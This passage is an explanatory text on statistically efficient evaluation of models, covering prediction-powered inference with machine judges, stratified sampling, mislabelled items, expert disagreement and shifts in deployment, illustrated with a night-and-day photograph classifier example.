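with $N$ machine labels, $n$ human labels and $\lambda$ equal to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the machine. Accurate machine labels make the intervals narrower, but inaccurate ones can make them wider than intervals from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses $\lambda$ from the data. A value of 0 ignores the machine.

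Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, apply a related correction separately to each group of questions. They derive the gain in efficiency for a group as

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)\,r^2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the group's items with human labels, and $r^2$ is the share of the variation in correctness that the machine signals explain within that group. If $r^2$ is zero, the gain is 1 and the machine labels add nothing.

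In the photograph example, suppose a machine judge catches 90% of the classifier's errors by day and wrongly objects to 0.5% of its correct answers. At night it catches 70% and wrongly objects to 30%. Its $r^2$ is 0.70 in A and 0.15 in C. If people label a tenth of the photographs in each region, the 108 daylight labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 293 labels would alone, but the 95 night labels are equivalent to only 110. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, using the judge would increase the standard error at night by about a tenth. A judge is likely to be weak on the same unusual inputs as the model it judges, so the method often saves the fewest human labels where the team most needs them.

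Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times across eight benchmarks. They also derive a version that weights groups by their share of deployment, but they test only the estimates for separate groups. The large gains show that machine signals can be very informative on standard benchmark questions, but they are weaker evidence that the signals would be as informative on the unfamiliar inputs of a new deployment.

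*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, and warns that planners who treat machine labels as correct will collect too few. Studies that choose items adaptively, as in active testing, also need a method that allows for this. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not affect which items people label next, although newer versions relax this assumption.

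### Search costs, doubtful labels and changing use

If 15% of use is at night, a team has to look through about 630 photographs to find 95 taken at night. If only 0.1% were at night, it would have to look through 95,000. With timestamps, the search takes almost no effort, even if some of them are wrong. The team can sample heavily among photographs with night timestamps and lightly among the rest, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as every photograph has a known chance of selection. If labels cost more in one region, the best split divides that region's share by the square root of the cost, so a region where labels cost four times as much gets half as many. A region that makes up 0.1% of use can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error. Searching for it is worthwhile mainly when failures there are serious, and the team should then report that region's error separately.

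Wrong labels are a greater problem for methods that seek out errors. In the study by Berrada and colleagues, active testing failed on one task, a set of sentences from film reviews, when the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate. They inspected the 45 sentences with the highest losses and found that 75% had wrong labels. Removing 136 high-loss sentences solved the problem, but about a third of those had correct labels, so this also discarded genuine model errors. Rechecking the labels would be safer than removing the sentences.

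The same problem affects benchmarks of images that models get wrong. On ImageNet-Hard, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't remove this bias. If people mislabel 10% of the night photographs, and their mistakes never match the classifier's, the measured night error is 46% instead of 40%, and the deployment estimate is 0.9 points too high. Mislabelling 2% of the daylight photographs would add 1.2 points, because daylight makes up more of the total.

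Experts disagree about the correct answer for some inputs. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of graders would have produced different numbers. If two experts disagree on 20% of night photographs, the classifier's night error can differ by up to 20 points depending on whose labels the team uses. The deployment error can differ by up to 3 points, which is more than twice the standard error from sampling. If a second expert labels a random part of the sample, the team can estimate how often the experts disagree and report the error under each expert's labels.

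Deployment also changes after the team has drawn its sample. If night use grows from 15% to 25% and the other two regions keep their relative proportions, the deployment error rises from 9.7% to 13.3%. With a stratified sample, the team can estimate the new error without new labels by weighting the same three error rates by the new shares. The standard error is then about 1.6 points. But if users start photographing something new, or a new camera changes how night photographs look, the old regional rates no longer apply. Labelling a few random inputs every day, instead of 300 at once, would let the team notice such changes, though each day's sample would be too small to measure them precisely.

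Replacing the model is less of a problem when each input has a fixed correct answer, since the team can run the new classifier on the photographs it has already labelled. Open-ended answers need new grading for every model. *EuroExec* points out that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts, and that the organisation may eventually have to repeat the whole study.
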